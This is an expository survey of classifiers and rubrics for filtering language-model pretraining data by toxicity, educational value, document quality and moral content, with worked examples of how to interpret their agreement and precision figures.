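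### What HarmFormer's score measures

A developer can avoid depending on a rented model by training a classifier on its labels, as Mendu and colleagues also did. They used TTP on GPT-4 Omni to label 3 million pages, 1 million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They selected about 250,000 of these for training and testing, leaving out most of the Safe pages so that the harmful ones weren't heavily outnumbered. The resulting classifier, HarmFormer, has 149 million parameters and a separate output for each of the five categories. It reaches an F1 of 0.85 on Toxic pages.

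HarmFormer's 0.85 is not directly comparable to the TTP prompt's 0.83, because the prompt itself supplied the reference labels for the 0.85, while experts supplied them for the 0.83. As with the small classifier in *Safety Pretraining*, HarmFormer's score measures how well it imitates a prompted model, not how well it agrees with people. The difference is clearest for self-inflicted harm, where HarmFormer's F1 against the prompt is 0.88 and the prompt's F1 against the experts is 0.69.

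No published figure compares HarmFormer with the experts, but two other figures allow a rough estimate. The prompt catches 79% of the pages the experts call Toxic, and HarmFormer catches 81% of the pages the prompt calls Toxic. If HarmFormer also catches 81% of the pages the prompt correctly calls Toxic, it would catch 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%, of the experts' Toxic pages, plus any it catches that the prompt missed. The true figure could well be higher, since obvious pages are presumably easy for both.

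The only outside test uses 1,680 short texts that OpenAI published for evaluating moderation tools. HarmFormer's F1 is 0.73, compared with 0.80 for TTP, 0.66 for Perspective API and between 0.66 and 0.70 for Llama Guard 3. This is decent evidence that HarmFormer recognizes toxic sentences, but little evidence of how well it handles long pages, where the scheme's main distinction is hardest to apply.

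Hatred is HarmFormer's worst category, with an F1 of 0.51 even against the prompt's own labels. Most of the false alarms are again reporting pages. HarmFormer reads only the first 1,024 tokens of a page, or roughly 750 words, which may contribute to these errors. On a longer version of the museum's page, the commander's order could fall inside that limit and the curator's note outside it. Doubling the limit from 512 tokens raised the overall F1 from 0.83 to 0.85, so more context helps at least a little.

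### How much of the web is Topical or Toxic

The 3 million labels also give an estimate of how common such pages are:

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual. C4 and FineWeb have fewer of these, but FineWeb is nearly as toxic as Common Crawl overall, mainly because the prompt labels 1.6% of FineWeb's pages Toxic for self-inflicted harm. Some of that 1.6% may be ordinary health advice, since the prompt has low precision in this category and FineWeb has more pages about health than Common Crawl does.

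Both filtered corpora have two to three times as many Topical pages as Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to the filtered corpora's larger share of news, health and law pages, and to Common Crawl's larger share of shopping sites. If the labels are roughly right, removing every page about a harmful subject would delete 14.5% of FineWeb, and nearly three quarters of the deleted pages would be Topical. That is a good argument for the scheme, provided that a scorer can apply it. Mendu and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on a corpus filtered this way, so the effect on model behavior is unknown.

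### From the test set to the open web

A precision of 0.87 suggests that about one deletion in eight would be a mistake. But precision depends on how common toxic pages are, and the test set has far more of them than the web. If $\pi$ is the share of toxic pages, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of non-toxic pages that the prompt wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

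Adding up the categories gives 167 toxic pages out of 491, or 34%. With a recall of 0.79, the prompt flags about 132 of them. A precision of 0.87 means it also flags about 20 of the other 324 pages, so $f$ is about 6%.

At the same error rates, if 3% of 1,000 web pages were toxic, the prompt would catch about 24 of the 30 toxic pages and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 970. Precision would fall from 0.87 to 24/83, or about 0.29. Most of the pages it would delete would be harmless, even though its error rates hadn't changed.

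This calculation is almost certainly too pessimistic. The non-toxic pages in the test set were deliberately hard, since up to 211 of the 324 were Topical. Most of the web is easier material, such as recipes and product listings. The prompt also labelled only 2.1% to 4.1% of web pages Toxic, fewer than it would have if it wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

The count of 167 is also uncertain, because a page that is Toxic in two categories appears twice. With 150 distinct toxic pages, precision at 3% prevalence would be 0.32 instead of 0.29, so the overlap has little effect. Precision depends much more on how difficult the harmless pages are to classify. If all 20 false alarms were Topical pages and the prompt never flagged a Safe one, precision would be about 0.78 on a web with 3% toxic and 7% Topical pages.

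The true value is probably between 0.29 and 0.78, which is too wide a range for deciding whether to delete a page or sample it less often. Experts could narrow it by labelling a few hundred random web pages that the prompt flagged, but Mendu and colleagues report no such check.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* prints some of the TTP prompt's decisions on short passages, and a few are odd. The passages come from HAVOC, a benchmark in which language models continue 10,376 snippets of web text and TTP labels the results. In the conference version, one snippet praises someone as thoughtful and open to questions, and the model's continuation adds that he lacked the know-it-all attitude of some doctors and took time to explain things. TTP labelled the snippet Topical and the continuation Toxic. The paper's main finding from HAVOC, that 26.7% of the models' outputs are harmful, relies on labels from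 the same prompt.

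## From one educational score to eighteen properties: FineWeb-Edu and propella-1

A recipe, a sales page and a legal essay would all be Safe under the Safe, Topical and Toxic scheme, although a developer may value them differently. FineWeb-Edu gives each page a single educational score, and propella-1 gives it 18 labels.

### FineWeb-Edu's educational score

To build FineWeb-Edu in 2024, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, score 460,000 random web pages for their usefulness in teaching. The prompt awards up to five points, one for each of these criteria (condensed):

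1. The page has some basic information on educational topics, even if it also has advertisements.
2. It touches on educational material but doesn't match educational standards closely, and may be superficial or disorganized.
3. It is fit for use in education, coherent, and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or a tutorial with exercises, at a level no higher than grade school.
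5. It is outstanding, thorough, easy to follow and free of non-educational or complex content.

Penedo and colleagues set the prompt's target level this low to keep the model from favoring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

The criteria don't quite work as separate points. Even a flawless textbook chapter would get only a 4, because it matches educational standards closely and so fails the second criterion. The model presumably treats the criteria as levels instead, as a human scorer probably would. Before giving the number, the model justifies its total in up to 100 words, so it can reason before it scores. The answer template in *Safety Pretraining* prevented this.

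Penedo and colleagues then trained a linear regression on 410,000 of the labels, using text embeddings from an existing model as input. They rounded the output to a whole number and kept every page that scored 3 or more. On the other 50,000 labelled pages, these decisions had an F1 of 82% against the Llama model's labels. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

Hugging Face chose the threshold by training small models on the pages above various cutoffs and comparing their benchmark results. A cutoff of 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests, so "educational" in FineWeb-Edu partly means useful for raising test scores. This cutoff leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Hugging Face's blog post *FineWeb* also describes a version with a looser filter and 5.4 trillion tokens.

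Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

The filter also changed the corpus's mix of topics. Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 pages from each dataset by topic and found that FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics. It had a smaller share on entertainment, on travel and real estate, and on business, finance and law.

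They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on FineWeb-Edu lowered perplexity on scientific preprints from 32.3 to 23.4, although the prompt was meant to keep technical papers from dominating. Perplexity rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit, and it also rose on 4chan and on all the tested forums of the "manosphere", a group of men's communities known for misogyny. Predictions of tweets also got much worse, especially for tweets in African American English. So filtering with a rubric that never mentions hatred or morality still removed some hateful text, along with a lot of ordinary conversation.

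*SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, deals with this by mixing datasets. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM, a more conversational corpus, gave better results on two tests of common sense. DCLM's filter was trained on instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The chosen mix was 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

### What one number hides

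Two invented pages illustrate what a developer loses by using a single score. The first, on an attorney's website, analyzes whether tenants can withhold rent when the heating fails. It sets out the statute, compares three conflicting court rulings, and argues carefully for one reading.

The second is a lesson on catalysts from a chemistry supply shop. It explains clearly how yeast speeds up the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide into water and oxygen, gives numbered steps for turning the reaction into a fountain of foam, and ends with questions and answers. After every step it urges the reader to buy the shop's concentrated peroxide, which it calls the only kind worth using. It doesn't mention that concentrated peroxide burns skin.

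Under FineWeb-Edu's prompt, the legal analysis probably gets a 1 or a 2, because schools don't teach it and it is too hard for children. The chemistry lesson gets about a 3, because it introduces a concept from the school curriculum and the prompt tolerates some extraneous material up to that score. The developer therefore deletes the legal analysis, despite its careful argument, and keeps the chemistry lesson with its advertisement. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, since any cutoff that lets in the legal analysis also lets in the chemistry lesson.

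Idahl and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that legal analysis and technical specifications may score low despite good reasoning, and that a page with a high educational score may still be full of marketing, outdated claims or personal information.

### How Idahl and colleagues wrote 8,000 words of rubric

In February 2026 they published propella-1, a family of three small models that label a document on 18 properties:

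| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Core content | Integrity, share of content versus navigation, length |
| Classification | One-sentence description, content type, business sector, technical content |
| Quality and value | Content quality, information density, educational value, reasoning |
| Audience and purpose | Audience level, commercial bias, time-sensitivity |
| Safety and compliance | Content safety, personal information |
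| Geography | Regional relevance, country relevance |

Writing the rubric took about two weeks. Idahl and colleagues began with many candidate properties from data curation practice. They merged those that overlapped and dropped any that didn't allow a distinct kind of filtering, which left 17. After each pilot round of annotation, they sharpened definitions, moved the boundaries between categories and settled ambiguous cases. Late in the process they added the one-sentence description so that English speakers could browse documents in languages they don't read.

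The resulting rubric is about 8,000 words long. It defines some boundaries numerically, so a page is "mostly content" if 70% to 89% of it is meaningful text, and "mixed" if the share is 40% to 69%. Educational value and reasoning can't be measured as a percentage of the page, so for these the rubric provides short decision trees, lists of telltale words and structures, and borderline examples with their correct labels. For instance, a math answer without any steps shows minimal reasoning, while the same answer with its intermediate equations is analytical.

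Other rules adapt the rubric to different languages. Scorers should expect different word counts in Turkish and Finnish, which express more in each word, and should check whether a Japanese text uses the right level of formality. They also shouldn't infer a region from a language. For example, an article in Spanish about Asian markets shouldn't be labeled Latin American.

The guidance for commercial bias and content safety is much less detailed, even though reasonable scorers are likely to disagree on both. Each has a definition for every level and a few general considerations, but neither has a decision tree or borderline examples with answers. Idahl and colleagues don't report how often the pilot annotators agreed on any of the properties, so it's hard to tell where the extra guidance was most needed or whether it helped.

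The reasoning label may reflect whether a text is written as an argument more than whether the argument is good. One rule of thumb gives a text at least the second-highest level if it has five or more words such as "because" or "therefore" per thousand tokens. An essay claiming that vaccines cause autism could easily pass that test.

### One page under three properties

These are the five levels of the three properties closest to value scores, with the rubric's opening line for each:

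| Educational value | Commercial bias | Content safety |
|---|---|---|
| High: "Clear instructional design and learning objectives" | None: "No commercial influence detected" | Safe: "Appropriate for all contexts" |
| Moderate: "Good instructional value with some learning potential" | Minimal: "Slight commercial context but maintains objectivity" | Mild concerns: "Minor issues that do not constitute major problems" |
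| Basic: "Limited educational content" | Moderate: "Some commercial influence on content" | NSFW: "Not safe for work or general audiences" |
| Minimal: "Little educational value" | Heavy: "Strong commercial bias throughout" | Harmful: "Potentially harmful content requiring careful handling" |
| None: "No educational content" | Pure marketing: "Entirely commercial/promotional content" | Illegal: "Illegal content requiring immediate rejection" |

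Several of these lines merely restate the name of the level, so scorers depend on the details that follow.

For educational value, the decision tree rates the chemistry lesson Moderate, because it has step-by-step instructions and exercises but no stated learning goals. However, one of the borderline examples rates a tutorial with tasks, checkpoints and solutions High. If the shop told readers what they should see after each step, its lesson would fit that example too. Another rule caps pages with heavy product pitches at Minimal unless they have "clear instructional scaffolding". The lesson seems to have that, but a scorer who disagreed would lower the label by two or three levels. A longer rubric can reduce guesswork, but each added rule may contradict an earlier one.

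Idahl and colleagues wanted properties that complement one another without overlapping, but the cap means advertising can lower a page's educational value as well as raise its commercial bias. A developer who filters on both properties may penalize a page twice for the same advertising.

For commercial bias, the lesson falls between Moderate and Heavy. Moderate covers pages that mix promotion with useful information, and the lesson does teach something. But the score also depends on whether a page mentions alternatives and drawbacks, and this one dismisses the alternatives and leaves out the burns. Heavy is probably the better label, though two careful scorers could differ by one level.

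Content safety is harder. The rubric lists dangerous how-to guides under Harmful, and a recipe for children that uses a corrosive liquid without gloves might qualify. But scorers must also consider intent, and the shop wants to teach chemistry and sell peroxide, not to hurt anyone. A scorer who gives more weight to intent would choose Safe. Neither level in between fits, since Mild concerns is for things like occasional profanity and NSFW is for sexual or graphic material. Scorers who disagree would therefore be three levels apart, and under quadratic weights that counts nine times as much as a disagreement between neighboring levels.

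The rubric does better on the museum's page about a massacre. It gives historical discussion of sensitive topics as an example of Mild concerns, and it has a general rule that context matters. A scorer could still choose NSFW if the survivor's testimony is graphic, but the page wouldn't get the same level as the commander's order would get by itself.

Separate labels also let a developer keep the legal analysis. Its educational value is probably Minimal, but its reasoning is Analytical and its commercial bias is low. A filter that accepts either good teaching or good reasoning, and rejects heavy commercial bias, keeps it and drops the chemistry lesson.

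### What an agreement of 0.779 means

To train the models, Idahl and colleagues had several large models label documents in 57 languages, using a prompt of about 14,000 tokens that contained the full rubric. They then fine-tuned small versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3 on those labels. The small models need a prompt of only about 800 tokens because they learned the rubric in training. They therefore take little compute to run, but a developer who wants to change a definition has to retrain the model instead of just editing the prompt.

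Content filters on some of the commercial models blocked the labelling of problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand. These are presumably the documents for which the content-safety label matters most. Idahl and colleagues don't say how many they labelled or what the documents contained, so the upper levels of the safety scale may be based on few examples and on a different mix of human and model judgement from the other levels.

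The test used 3,000 documents, with labels from Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the reference. Idahl and colleagues used a different measure for each type of property:

- For the 11 ordered properties, including educational value, reasoning, commercial bias and content safety, they used kappa with quadratic weights.
- For personal information, a yes-or-no label, they used F1.
- For the five properties that allow several labels at once, they divided the number of labels the two scorers had in common by the number that either had used. If one scorer puts the legal analysis under legal services and another under both legal services and real estate, the result is 1/2.

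The overall score is the average over all 17 properties (the one-sentence description doesn't count):

$$\text{overall} = \frac{11}{17}\,\overline{\text{QWK}} + \frac{1}{17}\,\text{F1} + \frac{5}{17}\,\overline{\text{IoU}}$$

Here $\overline{\text{QWK}}$ is the average weighted kappa and $\overline{\text{IoU}}$ is the average overlap. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779, the 1.7-billion-parameter model 0.737, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model 0.729. The largest beat Google's Gemini-3-Flash and every open model in the comparison, even though those models received the full rubric.

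This average is a poor guide to agreement on any single property. If agreement on content safety fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the average would drop by only 0.4/17, or about 0.024. Idahl and colleagues chart the agreement for each property separately, but in the text they say only that the models do well on all of them.

The result is useful to a developer who already trusts Gemini-3-Pro to apply this rubric, because a much smaller model can reproduce a good part of its work. As with HarmFormer, it doesn't show that the labels are right. If the large models all tend to call homemade science experiments safe, labeling the chemistry lesson safe counts as a success even if a chemistry teacher would disagree.

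Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their models and the reference may share biases, so that high agreement "could mask shared errors that human evaluation would reveal". They cite research showing that language models favor text that resembles their own output, and note that the reliability of language models as judges varies between languages. They also suspect that their test has too few documents per language to detect this variation. If the test set has the same mix of languages as the training data, it contains about 28 documents in Danish and 11 in Hindi.

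Idahl and colleagues are less cautious on the model's download page, where they treat Gemini-3-Pro's labels as ground truth and assume the labels are the "upper limit" of annotation quality. Under that assumption, every disagreement with Gemini-3-Pro counts as the small model's mistake, even when a person would side with the small model.

The download page also shows how the 4-billion-parameter model labels the text "Hi, its me Max." The model rates its information density as Dense, its content quality as Good and its value over time as Evergreen, and flags it for personal information. Dense is defensible because the text has no padding. But the rubric reserves Good for texts with "solid substantive value", and this greeting has little. A developer would have to combine several labels to filter out such a page, for instance by requiring a minimum length.

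Human labels are expensive, but even a modest number would help. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used human ratings of documents' educational value to choose which large model should act as the judge. One could also compare different models' labels for the same pages. NVIDIA's software documentation page *classifiers.fineweb_edu* describes a classifier trained on the same samples as FineWeb-Edu's, but with labels from Mixtral 8x22B instead of Llama. Pages on which the two classifiers disagree would be good ones for people to label.

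### Putting the labels to use

Idahl and colleagues have used the 4-billion-parameter model to label more than 3 billion documents. Labeling a million documents takes about 10 hours on an H100. The *Gaperon* classifier took less than half an hour of GPU time per million, so the 18 labels take more than 20 times as long as a simple quality score, ignoring any difference in hardware.

One use of propella-1 is to audit other filters. Nemotron-CC, a corpus from Nvidia, sorts web pages into five quality tiers using an ensemble of classifiers. Idahl and colleagues labelled 10,000 pages from each tier and found that quality and information density improve toward the top, but that the "high" tier still contains pages with heavy commercial bias or pure marketing.

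They also compared sources of German text. In FinePDFs, a collection of text from PDF files, 7.4% of documents have high educational value, compared with 0.6% in the German part of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. Across six languages in FineWeb-2, commercial bias and information density varied most. Idahl and colleagues attribute this to real differences between the languages' websites and conclude that each language needs its own thresholds. They may be right, but a scorer that rated Finnish marketing more harshly than Italian marketing would produce the same pattern, and only people who read both languages could rule that out.

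They haven't yet tested whether filtering with these labels produces a better language model, which they call "the ultimate measure of their utility".

### DataMan's criteria from a model

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did run that test in *DataMan*. They considered earlier rubrics too dependent on human intuition, so they asked a language model which properties of a text matter. They collected the documents with the highest and lowest 2% of perplexity from several sources and had GPT-4 explain why each one was so hard or easy to predict. After several rounds of refinement, they had 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality, professionalism and topic focus, plus an overall score, all rated from 1 to 5.

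A language model's explanations also draw on human intuitions, those in its training data, so the procedure may not be more objective than a team's discussions. Peng and colleagues report that the finished criteria correlate only weakly with perplexity, which they take as a sign that the criteria capture something new. It could equally mean that GPT-4 mostly listed the familiar virtues of good writing, and that the documents' perplexity had little influence on its list.

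Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human judgments on only twenty documents, ten that an independent group had rated highly and ten that it had rated poorly. Five annotators scored the documents on every criterion, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority more than 95% of the time. The test was easy because it deliberately left out mediocre pages, which scorers tend to disagree about. Peng and colleagues call the check subjective and hope that others will develop a more rigorous one.

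They then paid $13,858, or about 39 cents per document, to have GPT-4 label 35,700 documents, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reproduce its labels. This model gave exactly the same rating as GPT-4 about 80% of the time.

Their evidence from training is much stronger than their evidence from annotators. They scored a corpus of 447 billion tokens, selected 30 billion in various ways, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on each selection. On tasks demonstrated in the prompt, the models trained on selections by the 13 individual criteria scored 0.4% to 4.3% higher than one trained on text selected for educational value. Selecting only documents with an overall score of 5 worked best, and beat training on 50% more data chosen at random. So a single number can work well when the goal is general ability, provided it covers more than usefulness in school, but it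 doesn't help a developer who wants to know why a page got its score.

### Moral content and AI

Neither DataMan nor propella-1 is much use for finding out what a page treats as right or wrong. DataMan's only criterion that looks like a value score is sensitivity, and propella-1's is content safety. Given two well-argued essays, one for and one against letting a doctor lie to a dying patient, propella-1 should label both as Analytical, free of commercial bias and Safe. A developer who wanted a corpus with more defenses of honesty couldn't use the 18 labels to tell the two essays apart.

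None of the properties covers the portrayal of AI either. A short story about a household robot that deceives its owner and one about a robot that admits a mistake would both be labeled creative writing with no safety concerns. The rubric mentions AI under content type, but only to count chats between people and AI systems as conversations. The one-sentence descriptions come closest, since a developer could search them for robots and chatbots. They have to be neutral and shorter than about 100 characters, so the search would probably find many of the stories but often not show whether the robot was honest.

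## Labelling moral content: the moral foundations corpora and the Moralization Corpus

Psychologists and linguists already had schemes for labelling the moral content that DataMan and propella-1 leave out. Many of these schemes use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, each with a virtue and a matching vice. The table shows the five usual ones, with examples paraphrased from Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*:

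| Foundation | Example |
|---|---|
| Care / harm | Heartbreak at seeing children separated from their families |
| Fairness / cheating | A call for equal access to healthcare |
| Loyalty / betrayal | An appeal to stand with the troops |
| Authority / subversion | Advice to respect elders and tradition |
| Sanctity / degradation | A plea to protect marriage as sacred |

A foundation label records what kind of concern a text expresses, not which side it takes. Appeals to spare unborn children and to spare women from unsafe abortions would both get the care label.

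### Two corpora of short posts

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (2020) contains 33,686 tweets from seven areas of public debate. Its 23 trained annotators produced 128,454 annotations, so about four people read each tweet. For the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (2022), six trained coders labelled 17,885 comments from 12 forums on politics and everyday life. A text can get several foundation labels or none.

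The Twitter guidelines warn annotators that they must use weak signals of moral sentiment while avoiding "unfounded speculation about authorial intent". For example, annotators may disagree about whether a tweet saying the landlord has raised the rent again is a complaint about fairness or only a statement of fact.

Skorski and Landowska report how well the annotators agreed, using a statistic called PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa). They also include a news dataset, for which 654 crowd workers labelled about 55,000 passages.

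| Corpus | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any moral content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Reddit | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| News | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | |

The last column, which covers whether a text has any moral content, is blank for news because that dataset contains only positive labels. For Twitter and Reddit, this column has the lowest agreement, probably in part because a disagreement about any single foundation can turn into a disagreement about the whole text.

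### Rare labels and the adjusted kappa

For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is a rescaling of the raw agreement $p_o$:

$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1$$

The 0.83 for sanctity on Reddit therefore corresponds to raw agreement of just over 91%, and the 0.34 for any moral content on Twitter corresponds to 67%.

Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 comments and each marks 40 for sanctity, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 940 comments, or 94%, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.22, because the label is so rare that chance alone would produce about 92% agreement.

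PABAK is 0.88 for the same two coders because it sets the agreement expected by chance at 50%, as if each coder had marked half of the comments. This keeps a label's rarity from lowering the score, but it also means coders can score higher by ignoring rare labels. A coder who never marked sanctity would agree with either of the others on 960 comments and get a PABAK of 0.92, higher than the score for the two who tried to apply the label.

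The Reddit figures for loyalty, authority and sanctity may therefore be high mainly because these labels are rare there. Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average coder missed 55% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity, the label with the highest PABAK in the table.

### Modelling disagreement instead of taking a vote

To compare language models with people, researchers need to decide what counts as the right label when people disagree. A majority vote discards a foundation that only one of three annotators noticed, while the opposite rule, counting a foundation if anyone marked it, accepts every stray mark. In August 2025, Skorski and Landowska instead estimated how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be right, both at once. The probability that text $i$ has the true label $k$ is

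$$\Pr(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the label is and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the observed answer $y_{ij}$ when the true label is $k$. The estimation starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

In an invented case, 10% of tweets express care, and each of three annotators catches half of them. Two annotators also mark care in 5% of the other tweets, while the third, more careful annotator does so in only 1%. If only the careful annotator marks a tweet, a majority vote rejects the label. In the formula, the value for care is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 and the value against it is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0081, so the probability of care is 61%. If one of the less careful annotators had made the only mark, the probability would be 23%.

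Skorski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, treating each model as an additional annotator. They named the five foundations in the prompt and asked whether the text expressed each one, but didn't define any of them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a scorer's accuracy on texts that express a foundation and its accuracy on texts that don't.

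On individual foundations, the models scored 76% to 90% on Twitter, while the average annotator scored 67% to 75%. On Reddit, the models scored 72% to 91% and the average annotator scored 69% to 76%. Skorski and Landowska conclude that the models typically rank among the top 25% of annotators.

That conclusion doesn't hold for judging whether a text has any moral content. On Twitter, the models ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles. On Reddit, Claude ranked at the 57th percentile and the other two at the 14th. Each comparison included six coders and one model, so the 14th percentile, or one seventh, presumably means last place.

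Across the three datasets, people missed 52.7% of the foundations in the estimated labels, while the models missed 19.4%. The models had a higher false positive rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1%, which Skorski and Landowska describe as a slight increase. The increase was much larger for care on Twitter, where Claude wrongly marked 35.8% of the tweets without it, about five times the human rate of 6.9%.

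For a developer who wants to find pages about care, those false alarms could matter more than the misses. If 100 of 1,000 tweets expressed care, Claude would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 322 others, so its precision would be 22%. The average annotator would catch only 50 but wrongly flag only 62, so their precision would be 45%. Claude has the higher balanced accuracy because that measure gives the 100 positive tweets as much weight as the 900 negative ones.

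Some of the false alarms may also be correct. Skorski and Landowska looked at posts in which models labelled much more moral content than people did, and an independent expert agreed with the models in most cases. In one of these posts, someone urges the owner of a stolen cat to call the police. No annotator had found anything moral in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Reasonable people could disagree about the authority label, which Claude applied because the post appeals to the police.

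The design may also favor the models, since a model's own labels help determine the truth it is scored against. This should matter most for the news dataset, which has only about 1.3 human annotations per passage, so the model supplies over 40% of the labels. On that dataset, the models ranked at the 97th or 98th percentile for care.

### A stricter definition: value, demand and link

A foundation label doesn't show what a writer wants from the reader. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, label moralizations, which are arguments that use moral values to support a demand. A passage must meet three criteria:

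- It refers to at least one moral value.
- It contains an explicit or implicit demand to do something, refrain from something or take a position.
- It uses the value as a reason for the demand.

One example in the Moralization Corpus is a sentence saying that women still earn less than men, although the German constitution guarantees equality. A foundations coder would probably label it fairness, and perhaps also authority because it mentions the constitution. Under the corpus's stricter scheme, the annotator first identifies equality as the value and assigns it to fairness. The sentence makes no explicit demand, so the annotator writes out the implied one, that women should be paid equally. The word "although" links the value to the demand by presenting unequal pay as a breach of the guarantee, so the sentence counts as a moralization.

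A legal textbook might say that a court had to decide whether lower pay for women violates the guarantee of equality. The foundations coder could still mark fairness, but the sentence contains no demand, so it uses moral language neutrally. The boundary is often less clear, because almost any criticism implies that somebody should do something differently. In the Moralization Corpus, 47% of the demands are implicit.

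Becker and colleagues collected five-sentence German passages from seven genres, each containing at least one word from a dictionary of moral terms. The corpus has 11,503 passages, 21% of them moralizations. Two annotators trained in linguistics judged each passage independently, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements.

Three experts later re-examined the neutral passages in the test set and found 278 more moralizations, nearly two fifths of the test set's final total. The kappa of 0.71 didn't reflect these misses, because two annotators who overlook the same passage count as agreeing. Passages outside the test set haven't had this second review, so some of those labelled neutral are probably moralizations too.

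On a smaller set of 150 passages, two student assistants labelled 23% to 24% as moralizations, three more experienced project members labelled an average of 38%, and the language models labelled an average of 59%. All the annotators had the same detailed prompt as the models. Becker and colleagues think that familiarity with the project broadened people's idea of a moralization. If so, the written rubric doesn't fully convey the definition, and new annotators learn the rest from their colleagues.

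### Whether longer instructions helped

Becker and colleagues tried seven prompts on five models. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 for moralizations and the F1 for neutral passages:

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-5 mini | Command A | Llama 4 Scout | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Detailed steps | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
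| Detailed steps, ten examples | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Detailed steps, explanation | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Detailed steps, explanation, ten examples | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Annotation manual | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Annotation manual, explanation | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Every model did worst with the minimal prompt. Detailed steps raised the average score across the five models from 0.53 to 0.71, but replacing them with a prompt based on the annotation manual lowered it slightly, to 0.69. Only Command A, a model from Cohere, did best with the manual prompt, and Claude did much worse with it than with the detailed steps. Adding ten examples raised Llama's score but lowered Mistral's. A developer should therefore spell out the criteria, then test any additions on the model being used.

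The minimal prompt failed mostly because the models labelled too many passages as moralizations. Claude's published accuracy and recall imply that it flagged nearly nine in ten neutral passages. They also imply that at most 31% of the tested passages were moralizations, but in the final test set 45% are. Becker and colleagues may have scored the models against labels from before the re-examination, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

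Models often wrongly flagged a passage as a moralization because it contained words such as "duty" or "responsibility", even when the writer was only describing or quoting something. When they missed a moralization, it was usually because the demand was implicit. They were also poor at marking which words expressed a moral value, with an F1 of at most 0.22, though part of that low score comes from disagreement about where a phrase begins and ends.

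### Four things a moral score can mean

Developers who want to add "moral" text to a corpus, or remove it, could be looking for moral vocabulary, moral claims, good moral reasoning, or agreement with the rubric writer's values. These invented pages all deal with whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient:

| Page | Moral vocabulary | Moral claim | Good reasoning | Agrees with a rubric that favors honesty |
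|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of doctors' views on honesty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rant calling doctors who lie cowards who should lose their licenses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Careful essay in defense of the lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nurse's account of gently telling a patient the truth | Hardly any | No | No | Yes |

A dictionary search would find the first three pages. The Moralization Corpus scheme would select the rant and the essay. A moral foundations coder would probably label both, and might also label the nurse's account as care.

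Neither scheme measures the quality of the reasoning. Becker and colleagues state that they don't judge whether moralizations are good or bad, and another of their examples is the claim that immigrants take jobs from hardworking citizens and undermine "our values". A rubric for reasoning would have to score whether the facts are right, whether the value supports the demand, and whether the writer deals with objections. The essay could then score high even if the rubric writer rejects its conclusion. A rubric for agreement would give high scores to the rant and the nurse's account, which have almost nothing else in common.

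### From moral labels to training data

Two projects from 2026 connect lists of values to the training of language models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) labels data for agreement with particular values. It started from 211 rules that earlier researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A model removed rules that didn't describe a single clear behavior, that a reader couldn't judge from one exchange, or whose opposite a model would refuse to produce. Manual review then cut the remaining 106 rules to 66. The filter excluded some of the most serious rules, such as those about threats to humanity's existence, because models wouldn't write examples of breaking them.

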